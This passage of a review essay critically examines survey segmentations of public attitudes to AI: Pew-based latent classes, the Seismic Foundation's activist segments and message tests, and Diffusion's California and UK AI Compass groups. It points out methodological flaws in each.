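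Bao also gave each person a risk score and a benefit score, and the two scores together might predict these answers as well as the classes do. The classes are still useful for describing people who score high on both. A single scale from "against" to "for" would place them in the middle, along with people who have no view.

### Worries about AI in 2024

Americans became more concerned about AI between the two surveys. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew's trend on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. It was 52% in summer 2023 and 51% in August 2024, by which time about a third of adults had used a chatbot.

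Rafe and colleagues, civil engineers at Texas State University with an interest in self-driving cars, analysed a Pew survey of 5,410 adults, conducted mostly online between 12 and 18 August 2024. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. This makes national percentages more reliable than matching volunteers to the population does. The researchers left out the 155 people who had skipped any of their nine indicators.

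Six of the indicators measured concern, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely", about:

- bias in decisions made by AI
- the use of AI to impersonate people
- the misuse of personal information
- inaccurate information
- less connection between people
- job loss

The other three questions each had three possible answers. They covered whether AI makes people more excited or more concerned, whether it will ever reach a point where they would trust it with important decisions, and whether they worry more that the government will regulate it too much or too little.

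The analysis greatly compresses the answers. The nine questions allow 421,875 different sets of answers, and the 5,255 respondents gave 3,197 of them, so most sets that occurred were rare. The table lists the classes from most to least worried.

| Class | Share | Typical answer to the six worries | Would never trust AI with important decisions | More concerned than excited | Fear too little regulation |
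| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "extremely concerned" | 79% | 73% | 67% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "very concerned" | 68% | 54% | 65% |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "somewhat concerned" | 46% | not given | 44% |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | no typical answer | not given | not given | evenly divided |

Roughly half of the AI Ambivalent class were "not too" or "not at all" concerned about any given risk, and 38% thought they would one day trust AI with important decisions. Bao and colleagues used the same name for a different kind of group, whose members saw both high risks and high benefits. The Moderate Skeptics stand out mainly for being unsure. On trust, 35% of them chose "not sure", compared with 23% of all respondents, and on regulation 35% did, compared with 21%.

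In the two most worried classes, nearly equal shares, 67% and 65%, say regulation will "not go far enough". People who are "extremely" concerned about six separate harms are therefore about as likely to want more government action as those who are "very" concerned. This may be partly because the question captures little about how much regulation people want. Someone who wants slightly stricter rules and someone who wants to ban the technology would both give that answer.

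The six worries all concern harms that AI could already do in 2024, such as impersonation and the misuse of data, and none concerns catastrophe or loss of control. A campaigner who saw the name "Extreme Alarm" could therefore misread the class's 29% as the share of American adults who are extremely alarmed about where AI is heading. In the same Pew survey, 35% said it was extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, and 40% said the same of AI learning to think on its own. Rafe and colleagues used neither question, so their results don't show whether the people in Extreme Alarm also expect major harm, though a researcher with Pew's data could check quickly. The choice of questions limits other studies in the same way. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* also finds four classes of respondents, but bases them on beliefs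 about what generative AI will do to companies, consumers and workers.

### Who belongs to which class

Demographic and political traits together hardly predict the classes, but a few of them do shift the odds. Rafe and colleagues estimated how each trait changed the odds of being in one class instead of the Concerned Pragmatists, with the other traits held constant. The clearest result was for gender. The odds of being AI Ambivalent, the least worried class, were 1.96 times as high for men as for women. The whole sample has about 25 AI Ambivalent people for every 100 Concerned Pragmatists, which works out at very roughly 33 per 100 among men and 17 per 100 among women.

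People over 65 were less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to be in either the least worried class (odds ratio 0.49) or the most worried one (0.70). Compared with white respondents, Hispanic respondents had higher odds of being AI Ambivalent (1.64), and Black respondents had higher odds of being in Extreme Alarm (1.40). Education made no detectable difference.

Party made little difference. Republicans had slightly higher odds than Democrats of being in Extreme Alarm (odds ratio 1.20), but the odds fell slightly with each step towards conservatism (odds ratio 0.90), so the two effects roughly cancel for a conservative Republican. Both results are only just statistically significant, and two or three of the model's 54 such estimates would reach significance by chance alone.

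Independents had about twice the odds of being Moderate Skeptics (2.09), and Rafe and colleagues read this as a sign that political disengagement goes with a moderate view of AI risk. But they counted people who lean towards a party as members of it, so the independents were only the 6% or so of Pew's sample who declined to lean either way. The Moderate Skeptics are the class whose members say "somewhat" and "not sure". The result may therefore only show that people who avoid committing themselves on party also avoid committing themselves on AI.

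### The test with driving questions

Rafe and colleagues tested the classes on nine questions about driving from the same Pew survey, which had not been used to build the classes. Respondents said whether each of six hazards was a major problem in their community (scored 1), a minor problem (2) or not a problem (3), so lower averages mean more concern.

| Hazard | Extreme Alarm | Concerned Pragmatists | Moderate Skeptics | AI Ambivalent |
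| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers distracted by phones | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 1.45 |
| Aggressive driving | 1.35 | 1.41 | 1.61 | 1.55 |
| Speeding | 1.38 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 1.59 |
| Drink-driving | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Danger to cyclists and pedestrians | 1.54 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.79 |
| Driving on marijuana | 1.74 | 1.78 | 1.87 | 1.90 |

People who worry more about AI also see more danger on the roads. The gap between the most and least worried classes is modest but consistent, at about a quarter to a half of a standard deviation, judging by the spread of answers in the full sample. Members of the Extreme Alarm class also reported seeing road rage most often.

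Rafe and colleagues say that greater concern about AI maps "monotonically" onto greater concern about driving, meaning that each step up in one goes with a step up in the other. The table supports a simpler pattern, in which the two classes more worried about AI see the roads as more dangerous than the two less worried classes, and the differences within each pair are mostly small. Extreme Alarm and the Concerned Pragmatists are almost equally concerned about phones and speeding. The Moderate Skeptics are less concerned about aggressive driving than the AI Ambivalent.

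The ninth question asked whether AI would drive people better or worse than a human driver, and the order of the classes changed. The Moderate Skeptics had the highest average (2.64) and the AI Ambivalent the lowest (2.32). Rafe and colleagues describe a high score as a preference for human drivers, and conclude that opinions on this question follow trust in AI rather than worry about it. This result is the main sign of a second dimension besides worry.

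It probably rests on a coding mistake. Rafe and colleagues describe the answers as a four-step scale from "AI much better" to "humans much better", but the questionnaire that McClain and colleagues reproduce offered no such scale. Its four answers, in order, were that AI would do this better (19%), worse (37%), about the same (20%), or "not sure" (23%). Numbering them 1 to 4 in that order gives an average of

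$$\frac{19\times 1+37\times 2+20\times 3+23\times 4}{99}\approx 2.47$$

The four class scores, weighted by class size, also average 2.47. An ordering from "AI better" to "AI worse", with the other two answers in between, would have given about 2.8. Rafe and colleagues therefore appear to have kept the questionnaire's numbering, in which the highest score means "not sure" and "about the same" counts as more hostile to AI than "worse".

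If that's right, the Moderate Skeptics' high score may only mean that many of them were unsure, as they were about trust and regulation. The explanation based on trust was also weak. Rafe and colleagues say the Moderate Skeptics have the second-highest distrust of AI, but by their own figures two other classes distrust it more (79% and 68%, against 46%).

The question about whether local driving has become safer or less safe over five years seems to have a milder form of the same problem. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2024), 7% of respondents chose the sixth option, "not sure", and the class averages match the responses only if Rafe and colleagues scored that answer as the most pessimistic. The six hazard questions did not offer "not sure", so the main finding about road dangers still holds.

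### A worldview, a worrier or a way of answering

People who worry about deepfakes also tend to think that their neighbours drive too fast. Rafe and colleagues offer this finding as evidence for the Cultural Theory of Risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out in 1982. According to this theory, people's ideas about how society should work shape which dangers they notice and fear.

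But the theory's distinctive prediction is that people with different worldviews will fear different things. Egalitarians, for instance, should worry about the products of big business, and believers in hierarchy should worry about crime and disorder. People who rate every danger highly, from biased algorithms to drunk drivers, are weak evidence for the theory. Pew's survey also had no questions about such worldviews. The closest predictor was political ideology, which was almost unrelated to class membership.

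A simpler explanation is that some people worry more than others about everything, which fits the hazard results well. Another is that people in the same class may share circumstances that affect both kinds of answer. Women, for example, might worry more about both AI and traffic, and people who live on busy roads see more bad driving. Rafe and colleagues compared the class averages on driving without adjusting for gender, age or place, and acknowledge that unmeasured factors could be responsible.

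The classes may partly reflect how people use answer scales. Some respondents favor the ends of a scale and others avoid them, whatever the subject. This is a serious concern for this study in particular because three of the four classes correspond to the answers "somewhat", "very" and "extremely". Pew showed some respondents the options in reverse order, which guards against people who always tick the first box but not against people who always choose the strongest word.

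A tendency to choose extreme answers can't fully explain the results. First, Extreme Alarm and the Concerned Pragmatists also differ on questions that have no scale of intensity, by 11 points on whether they would ever trust AI with important decisions and by 19 points on whether they are more concerned than excited. Second, the Concerned Pragmatists mostly stop short of the strongest answer about AI, but when asked about phones and speeding on the roads, they choose the strongest answer, "major problem", about as often as Extreme Alarm does. If a tendency to choose extreme answers were driving the results, the gap on the road questions should have been larger between these two classes than between any others, but it is one of the smallest.

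That leaves a broader habit of rating any problem as a large one, which nobody can distinguish from real worry with these nine outcomes. Other questions in the same survey could help. Pew asked how likely AI was to make people more productive and happier, on a scale from "not at all likely" to "extremely likely". People who are truly alarmed about AI should mostly give low answers to these, while people who rate everything highly should give high ones. If many members of Extreme Alarm also expected great benefits, they would look much like the ambivalent class of 2020, and it would be unclear whether people in either class hold two strong opinions about AI or just tend to choose strong answers in surveys.

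## The Seismic Foundation's search for people ready to act, in five countries

The Seismic Foundation wanted to find people who worry about AI and are also likely to do something about it, such as sign a petition, join a protest or contact a politician. This was a narrower aim than that of Bao and colleagues and Rafe and colleagues, who wanted to describe American opinion as a whole. Seismic is a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In the press release for its report on the survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), Seismic declared that the public was ready to mobilise. Trippenbach and colleagues explained the method that November in a paper that Seismic wrote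 with the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State. The paper names no funder.

In the survey, 60% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, and 52% of parents would worry if their child made friends with an AI. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with the current rules by three to one. But Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI ranks low among the public's priorities, even though many people express concern when prompted. A campaign can't expect such concern to lead to much action, so Seismic looked for the people most likely to act.

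### From fifteen sliders to twenty segments

The indicators were fifteen questions about AI and the world at large. Each gave two opposite statements, and respondents moved a slider to show where they stood between them. An invented example is "AI will create more jobs than it destroys" against "AI will destroy more jobs than it creates". Seismic meant the statements to be polarising, which helps to sort people into groups but may make the public look more divided than it is.

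The analysts rescaled every slider to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They weighted respondents to match the population within each country and gave the five countries equal weight, which kept American opinion from dominating. Each Pole in the sample represents roughly 15,000 adults and each American more than 130,000, yet both had about the same influence on the segments. Trippenbach and colleagues list the equal weighting as a limitation because the countries differ in population and in their influence on AI.

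The next step was principal component analysis, which replaces the fifteen answers with a new set of scores called components. Each component is a weighted sum of all fifteen answers. The first uses whatever weights make people's scores vary the most, and each later one varies as much as it can while staying uncorrelated with those before it. The weights v_k and the variance λ_k of component k come from the matrix Σ of correlations between the sliders:

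$$\Sigma v_k=\lambda_k v_k,\qquad \text{share of variance}=\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{15}\lambda_j}$$

Sliders that measure much the same thing mostly combine into one component, so five similar questions no longer count five times. In Seismic's data, the first three components accounted for 49% of the variance, about as much as seven of the original sliders.

The analysts then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the component scores. They used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to choose twenty segments, and assigned each respondent to the most probable one. They selected five segments whose members were more inclined than average to take civic action and were either unusually worried about some aspect of AI or thought their jobs were exposed to it. The paper does not describe the other fifteen, which presumably contain most of the public.

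### How many dimensions?

The paper doesn't say how many of the fifteen components went into the mixture model, and the result depends heavily on that number. According to the published formulas, each segment has its own centre, its own width in every direction and its own correlations between components. With K segments in d dimensions, the model has

$$(K-1)+Kd+K\,\frac{d(d+1)}{2}$$

parameters. The table shows what this means for twenty segments and 10,000 people. Its last column gives the improvement in fit that BIC demands for one more segment.

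| Components kept | Parameters for twenty segments | BIC penalty for one more segment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 199 | 92 |
| 5 | 419 | 193 |
| 10 | 1,319 | 608 |
| 15 | 2,719 | 1,253 |

If the analysts kept all fifteen components, the model had fewer than four people per parameter. Each person supplied fifteen answers, which helps, but a segment of a few hundred people would still need 135 parameters to describe its centre and shape, and many of those estimates would be poor. If the analysts kept only three components, the model was a reasonable size but ignored half the variation in the answers. Each added segment would also have needed few extra parameters, which makes the choice of twenty less convincing.

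Principal component analysis could only have affected the segments by dropping components. A mixture model of this type has the same best solution however the analyst rotates or stretches the axes, so the analysis would have changed nothing if all fifteen components were kept. Trippenbach and colleagues say they preferred this model to k-means partly because k-means doesn't account for some components explaining more variance than others. They have this backwards, because components that vary more dominate the distances in k-means unless the analyst rescales them, while the mixture model is unaffected by scale.

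There may also be a mistake in the weighting. The formulas multiply each person's answers by the square root of their survey weight. This is correct for computing weighted correlations, but the formulas also use the multiplied answers to compute the scores that go into the mixture model. A person with a weight of 2 would therefore score twice as far from the average as a person with a weight of 0.5 who gave the same slider answers, and the two could land in different segments. This would also distort the shape of the data, which could produce extra segments when BIC is used to choose the number. The mistake may be only in the write-up and not in the analysts' code.

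Even without these problems, twenty would be a doubtful number. BIC tends to choose too many groups when the answers don't form bell curves, and these answers are unlikely to, because people tend to leave sliders at the ends or in the middle. Twenty may just be the number of bell curves needed to approximate an irregular spread of answers from 10,000 people. The paper doesn't give the BIC scores for other numbers of segments, the classification error, or a check on a second sample.

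### The five segments

The two segments that Trippenbach and colleagues describe at length are small. They put the **Tech-Positive Urbanites** at 20.2 million people across the five countries and the **World Guardians** at 31.2 million. These are about 4% and 7% of the countries' roughly 470 million adults.

Tech-Positive Urbanites use AI keenly and are more willing than most people to let it manage their finances or mentor their children. They are also very worried about it, especially for their own jobs, which are mostly mid-level office jobs and often technical. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. They tend to be highly educated, follow the news closely, prefer international sources, and protest more often than others in their country. This makes them similar to the ambivalent class that Bao and colleagues found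 in 2020. In focus groups, they connected AI with inequality and a wider loss of control. One participant from Illinois complained that "tech bros" just see dollar signs.

World Guardians (called "Globalist Guardians" in the press release) worry more about society than about their own jobs. They are richer and slightly older than average, socially progressive, and like traditional television news. They vote, sign petitions and worry about climate change. Among them, 57% are concerned about AI making decisions in warfare, 54% about it doing so in politics, and 49% about AI replacing human relationships. The segment also has the highest share of people who think there is too little regulation of AI, at 60%.

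The other three segments are the Anxious Alarmists, the Diverse Dreamers and the Stressed Strivers. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *One of the most comprehensive public opinion studies to date* briefly describes them, but it is a summary of Seismic's report written by ChatGPT-4o and may contain errors. It describes the Anxious Alarmists as seeing AI as one more symptom of a society in decline, the Diverse Dreamers as hopeful but cautious and concerned about children's safety and inclusion, and the Stressed Strivers as overwhelmed by daily life, at risk of losing their jobs and unsure what to believe. The summary also calls the Anxious Alarmists "disengaged" but states that all five groups are more politically active than average, so either the chatbot made a mistake or the Anxious Alarmists are an odd choice for a group "primed for civic action".

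Sander Volten, who founded Seismic, called the five groups "tinder-dry" in the press release and predicted that a single scandal or round of layoffs could set off a blaze. American opinion has since turned further against AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that worry, including about jobs, was still rising in June 2026. These results broadly fit Volten's forecast, but neither poll sorted people into Seismic's segments, so they don't show whether the five groups moved first or are still the same size.

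### Active because Seismic chose active people

Trippenbach and colleagues write that the two main segments are more likely to take part in civic action. Seismic selected the segments for this trait, so the result is a consequence of the selection rather than a discovery.

Selecting the highest of many groups also exaggerates how much they differ from the rest. Suppose that 30% of people in each of the twenty segments had signed a petition, and that the survey reached 500 people per segment. By chance alone, the five segments with the highest results would average about 32.5%. The real differences may well be much larger than this small error, since the paper says that Tech-Positive Urbanites take civic action "much more often" than average. However, it doesn't give a figure.

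People who are active in general, such as those who march about the climate or vote in every election, won't necessarily be active on AI. They may have no time left for it, or may not think it a matter for politics. Trippenbach and colleagues call these segments the easiest to mobilise, but they didn't try to mobilise anyone. They could test this claim by classifying a new sample with the same model, inviting everyone in it to sign a real petition about AI, and counting how many people in each segment sign.

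Seismic also selected its target audience indirectly. Its analysts grouped people by fifteen attitudes and chose the segments with high average concern about AI and civic action. This method includes people who are neither worried nor active, and leaves out worried activists in the other fifteen segments. The survey measured both traits, so the analysts could have selected everyone who scored high on both. But the segments also help advertisers decide where to buy space, by showing for example that World Guardians watch television news while Tech-Positive Urbanites read the foreign press. Whether that is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how closely members match the description of their segment.

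### Eighteen messages, six themes

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Seismic tested eighteen messages, three on each of six themes, on a new online sample of 1,063 Americans, with quotas and weights to match the population. The test used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), in which people repeatedly choose the most and least compelling message from a small set. Each respondent saw fifteen sets of four and judged each message by how likely it was to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

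| Theme | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Jobs | highest average score |
| Children | also high, and the most consistent across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | modest |
| Mental health | below zero, but about zero without one unpopular message |
| Inequality | below zero |
| Existential risk | lowest average score |

A message scores zero if people chose it as the most compelling about as often as they chose it as the least compelling. Unlike ratings, forced choices prevent a respondent who likes everything from giving every message top marks. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, which was enough to compare individual messages.

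Three messages are a small sample of a whole theme, though. One mental health message ("AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore") lowered the score for its theme, and a badly written message or two could have done the same to existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the theme matters more than the wording, but acknowledge that they tested only a few of the possible messages. Weapons of mass destruction got a middling score even though that theme is also about catastrophe. People may have less trouble with the scale of a disaster than with one they can't picture.

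According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and messages about children did well even among people without children.

MaxDiff scores are relative. Every set produces one winner and one loser, so the scores rank the six themes without showing whether any of them would bring people onto the streets. They also rely on people's own predictions of what would move them, which may be wrong. Seismic's own focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

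For a segmentation study, the most important gap is that the published results divide respondents by age, gender, parenthood and vote, but not by attitude segment. The abstract describes Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians as "particularly receptive" to messages about everyday harms, but these results don't show how either segment responded. Tech-Positive Urbanites fear for their jobs, so it is plausible that they would like the messages about jobs. The response of World Guardians is harder to predict. They worry about AI in warfare and about the world their grandchildren will live in, so they might be more open than most people to a warning about catastrophe.

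### Can talk of extinction persuade people?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons to expect warnings of extinction to fail. People push away thoughts of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and focus most on what affects them personally. All three reasons come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown directly that they apply to AI.

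Studies that measured changes of mind were more encouraging for those who talk about extinction. In a pilot study, Wilson gave people a three-minute article on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it.

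Neither result is strong evidence about the general public. The Harvard audience chose to attend and was already alarmed, and people who have just read an article may say it affected them because they think the researcher hopes it did. But both results could be consistent with Seismic's. A message about extinction might make people more worried even if they pick a message about jobs when they have to choose between the two. None of the three studies measured which message leads to more letters to politicians, which a campaigner would want to know.

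Some campaigners have done the opposite of what Seismic advises. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes ControlAI, a British non-profit that pays popular YouTube creators to make videos about the danger of extinction. One such video drew 1.6 million views, compared with about 8,000 for everything on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026. Another creator, Drew Spartz, had a video that did poorly until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views. These warnings can hold people's attention, but views don't show whether anyone went on to act, and a famous presenter would attract viewers on many subjects.

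### From everyday harms to rules about catastrophe

Seismic is interested in everyday harms, such as those to jobs and children, partly as a way to get governments to guard against catastrophe too. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns about jobs, children and relationships make AI a more salient issue, and that politicians who hear complaints from many different groups then feel pressure to act. They argue that the resulting laws create institutions that can also deal with catastrophic risks.

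Their example is the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Public anger about these deaths could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against larger dangers. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single cause. They cite Google searches as evidence that everyday harms attract more interest. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news of a 16-year-old Californian's death, while the 2023 international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park had little effect on searches for "AI extinction". They warn that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

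They also acknowledge that the plan could fail. Governments might stop at age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without building any capacity to deal with greater risks. Companies might organise against the campaign and dismiss it as a moral panic. They call the environmental comparison "a heuristic, not a prediction", and say success would depend on campaigners who keep pushing after the first law passes.

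Their example of a useful law starts from harm to children, but the theme that scored highest was jobs, which creates a further difficulty they don't discuss. Fear of unemployment would more naturally lead to retraining schemes, benefits or limits on automation, none of which would help much if an AI system escaped human control. The most popular message may therefore have the weakest connection to the policies the campaign ultimately wants. The theme of harm to children scored nearly as well in the test and fits the argument much better.

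Trippenbach and colleagues agree with the policy writer Anton Leicht that a mass movement devoted narrowly to AI safety would be a mistake, but they think a broader one is necessary. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* takes a similar view, and criticises the safety community for raising the alarm before it had built a coalition with broad appeal. However, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) concludes that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. If that is right, a campaign that makes AI a political issue could lose some of the supporters it set out to find.

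## The AI Compass surveys of California and Britain

The AI Compass surveys place every respondent in a named group, as Yale's Six Americas do, whereas Seismic described only the segments it hoped to mobilise. They come from Diffusion, a strategy firm whose clients include governments, foundations, advocacy groups and companies. Daniel Stone, who runs the firm, studies the metaphors people use for AI and is affiliated with the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge. Diffusion says he advises politicians, non-profits and technology companies on building public support for AI regulation.

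TechEquity, a Californian organisation that argues for tighter rules on technology companies, commissioned the first survey. The MacArthur Foundation supported it, according to the foundation's *People in California Want Strong Laws Governing AI*. TechEquity could use the results in its dispute with a state privacy agency. Its *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025) begins by complaining that the agency weakened its rules on automated decisions under pressure from industry, and disputes the agency's view that voters didn't want restrictions. The two organisations worked together again on a set of policy memos in April 2026. The memos combine new polling, based on the same approach to segmentation, with research into the technology industry's lobbying, according to Diffusion's *An AI Agenda for California's Next Leaders*.

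The Minderoo Foundation paid for the British survey. In *The UK AI Compass*, Stone (2026) states that the foundation had no role in the design, analysis or conclusions, and he declares no competing interests. He also writes that philanthropy funded the work "rather than any client". This somewhat overstates his distance from the funder, since he thanks two of the foundation's staff for their guidance and belongs to a research centre that shares its name. Nothing suggests that the foundation influenced the figures. But the report is a campaign guide as well as a survey. It makes 39 recommendations to politicians, campaigners, funders and regulators, and recommends a message that casts "a handful of US tech billionaires" as the villain. Stone labels most of his strategic advice so that readers can tell it from the findings.

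### Five groups in California

Diffusion carried out the Californian survey online with two American firms, Lake Research Partners and Voss Strategy, between 29 April and 8 May 2025. The 1,400 respondents were a core sample of 1,000 adults and three extra samples: 100 Black adults, 100 Asian American and Pacific Islander adults, and 200 "tech-savvy" adults. The label "tech-savvy" is misleading, because to qualify people had to be registered voters who followed the news, took part in politics, used at least three online platforms and often posted their political opinions. This group made up 12% of the final weighted sample. The weights covered gender, age, race, region and education, and neither Diffusion nor TechEquity says whether 12% is the group's true share of the population. If the true share is lower, the survey overstates how politically active Californians are.

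To group respondents, Diffusion's *California AI Compass* first used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scales that could explain why certain answers go together. The analysts applied it to sets of questions about values, worldviews, risks and emotional responses to AI, and each set seemed to reduce to one main scale. They then ran k-means clustering on the questions most closely tied to each scale, trying four, five and six clusters, and found the five groups easiest to interpret.

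The analysts also set out to find particular profiles, such as "base support", "strong opposition" and "mixed/ambivalent", and broke up large clusters of about 600 people to find smaller types within them. These are the categories a campaign uses for its supporters, its opponents and everyone else. Hennig calls this approach constructive clustering, and it is a reasonable way to plan a campaign. But it is poor evidence for Diffusion's claim that each group is a "coherent cultural tribe", because k-means would have produced five groups from any data.

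| Group | Share | More excited about AI | More concerned | Have used a chatbot | Typical members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market Optimists | 14% | 72% | 18% | 87% | 66% men, mid-career, often in technology |
| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | 68% | about 20% | about 90% | 64% men, often in technology |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | about 18% | 63% | 59% | 57% women, slightly older than average |
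| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | 12% | 75% | 58% | 59% women, the youngest group |
| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 2% | 96% | 41% | 61% women, the oldest group |

Diffusion's text doesn't give the three figures marked "about". The figure for the Cautiously Disengaged is the share left after subtracting the concerned and the unsure. The two for the Hopeful Regulators are worked out from the statewide totals (55% concerned and 66% having used a chatbot) and could be off by several percentage points.

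Market Optimists expect to gain personally from AI and trust markets more than officials. Hopeful Regulators are almost as enthusiastic but think AI will turn out well only if the government sets rules. Pragmatic Skeptics worry about jobs, inequality and privacy, though they accept that AI can solve problems and make people more productive. Alarmed Populists feel powerless and expect the rich to benefit. The Cautiously Disengaged lean towards concern, but 19% of them aren't sure what they feel, the highest share of any group.

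Diffusion's two accounts of this last group conflict. *Mapping California’s AI Tribes, From Optimists to Alarmed Populists* (Stone, 2025) calls its members "civically engaged in general, yet disengaged on AI", but the full report says their civic engagement is the lowest of any group. A campaign would treat civically engaged people quite differently from unengaged ones.

Diffusion presents the Market Optimists and Hopeful Regulators as the strongest case for sorting people by attitude, because they are demographically similar but reach opposite conclusions about regulation. However, the Market Optimists are the only group that leans Republican, while most Hopeful Regulators are Democrats. Much of the difference between them may reflect the parties' usual disagreement about the role of government, which a pollster could have found by asking AI enthusiasts how they vote.

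Demographic traits also seem to matter more in California than the phrase "tribes, not demographics", a heading in Stone's article, suggests. About two thirds of each enthusiastic group are men, and most members of the other three are women. TechEquity calls gender the strongest dividing line in the survey. Among registered voters with a college degree, men under 50 were more often excited than concerned by 24 points. Among women over 50 without a degree, concern led by 61 points. (Comparing two such carefully chosen subgroups exaggerates the divide, but it is still a large one.)

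Some details of the profiles rest on very few people. Diffusion recommends Sacramento for messages about regulation because 16% of Pragmatic Skeptics live there, compared with 12% of the whole sample. The survey reached about 200 Pragmatic Skeptics, so the difference amounts to roughly eight people. The report also describes Alarmed Populists as concentrated in Los Angeles County and the Bay Area, but by its own figures 25% of them live in the first and 20% in the second, compared with 26% and 20% of everyone else in the survey.

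Diffusion asked people to explain AI to a friend and sorted about 1,300 answers by the metaphors in them. More than half of the Pragmatic Skeptics (52%) described AI as a machine, and one called it "just a different computer". Machines were the most common metaphor in every group except the Alarmed Populists, who drew most often on myth and science fiction (30%), with phrases like "knower of all". Market Optimists were split between a machine (25%) and something with a body or brain (23%). The analysts apparently didn't use these answers to build the groups, and respondents chose their own words, so the results suggest that the groups differ in more than how worried they are. Age and experience could account for some of these differences, since the Skeptics are the youngest group and the Populists are both the oldest and the least likely to have used a chatbot. Diffusion doesn't report how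 often two people coding the same answer would agree on the metaphor.

### Six groups in Britain

YouGov surveyed 2,911 British adults online between 27 November and 19 December 2025. The total included extra samples of 250 Black adults, 250 Asian adults and 400 voters in marginal constituencies, where the winner of the 2024 election led by less than three percentage points. Weighting matched the sample to the population by age, gender, region, ethnicity and education. It also removed 137 people who wouldn't state their ethnicity or education, leaving 2,774. The weights don't include the type of constituency, so voters in marginal seats may be overrepresented in the national figures.

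Stone gives a margin of error of 2.7 points for the full sample after weighting. A simple random sample with that margin would have had only

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5}{0.027}\right)^2\approx 1{,}317$$

people. The extra samples and the weighting therefore cost about half of the survey's precision. On the same basis, a percentage for one of the smallest groups could be wrong by about eight points in either direction.

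The analysts replaced k-means with latent class analysis for the segmentation. Stone writes that the indicators covered concern, excitement, trust, the pace of AI development, and who will benefit, and that the resulting groups "closely mirrored" the Californian ones. He therefore kept the Californian structure, except that he split the disengaged group into an Uncertain Middle and the Disengaged Traditionalists to show differences in how engaged and certain people were.

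This description leaves it unclear how much the groups came from the model and how much from the analysts' choices. A latent class analysis with six classes estimates all six afresh, and has no setting for keeping four groups from an earlier study and dividing the fifth. Perhaps the five-class solution resembled California's and the sixth class happened to split the disengaged, as often happens when analysts add a class. Or perhaps the analysts picked the solution that looked most like California's, which would make the resemblance much weaker evidence that the same groups exist in both places. Some groups with the same name also differ widely. For example, 68% of Hopeful Regulators were more excited than concerned in California, compared with 42% in Britain.

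| Group | Share | More excited | More concerned | AI is moving too fast | The wealthiest will benefit most | Trust the government to control AI | Have used an AI tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 58% | 27% | 28% | 52% | 41% | 81% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 42% | 46% | 57% | 61% | 38% | 83% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 14% | 62% | 51% | 49% | 17% | 44% |
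| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 6% | 81% | 75% | 86% | 10% | 82% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 5% | 83% | 74% | 63% | 10% | 31% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | under 1% | 97% | 89% | 88% | 3% | 52% |

The British **Market Optimists** are 66% men and often work in technology. They are the only group in which most people are excited about AI, and the only one in which most people think its pace is about right. Even so, half of them expect most of the benefits to go to the wealthiest households and corporations.

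**Hopeful Regulators** use AI as much as the Market Optimists do, and 22% of them work in technology or biotechnology. They are almost evenly divided between excitement and concern. They and the Pragmatic Sceptics have the lowest median age.

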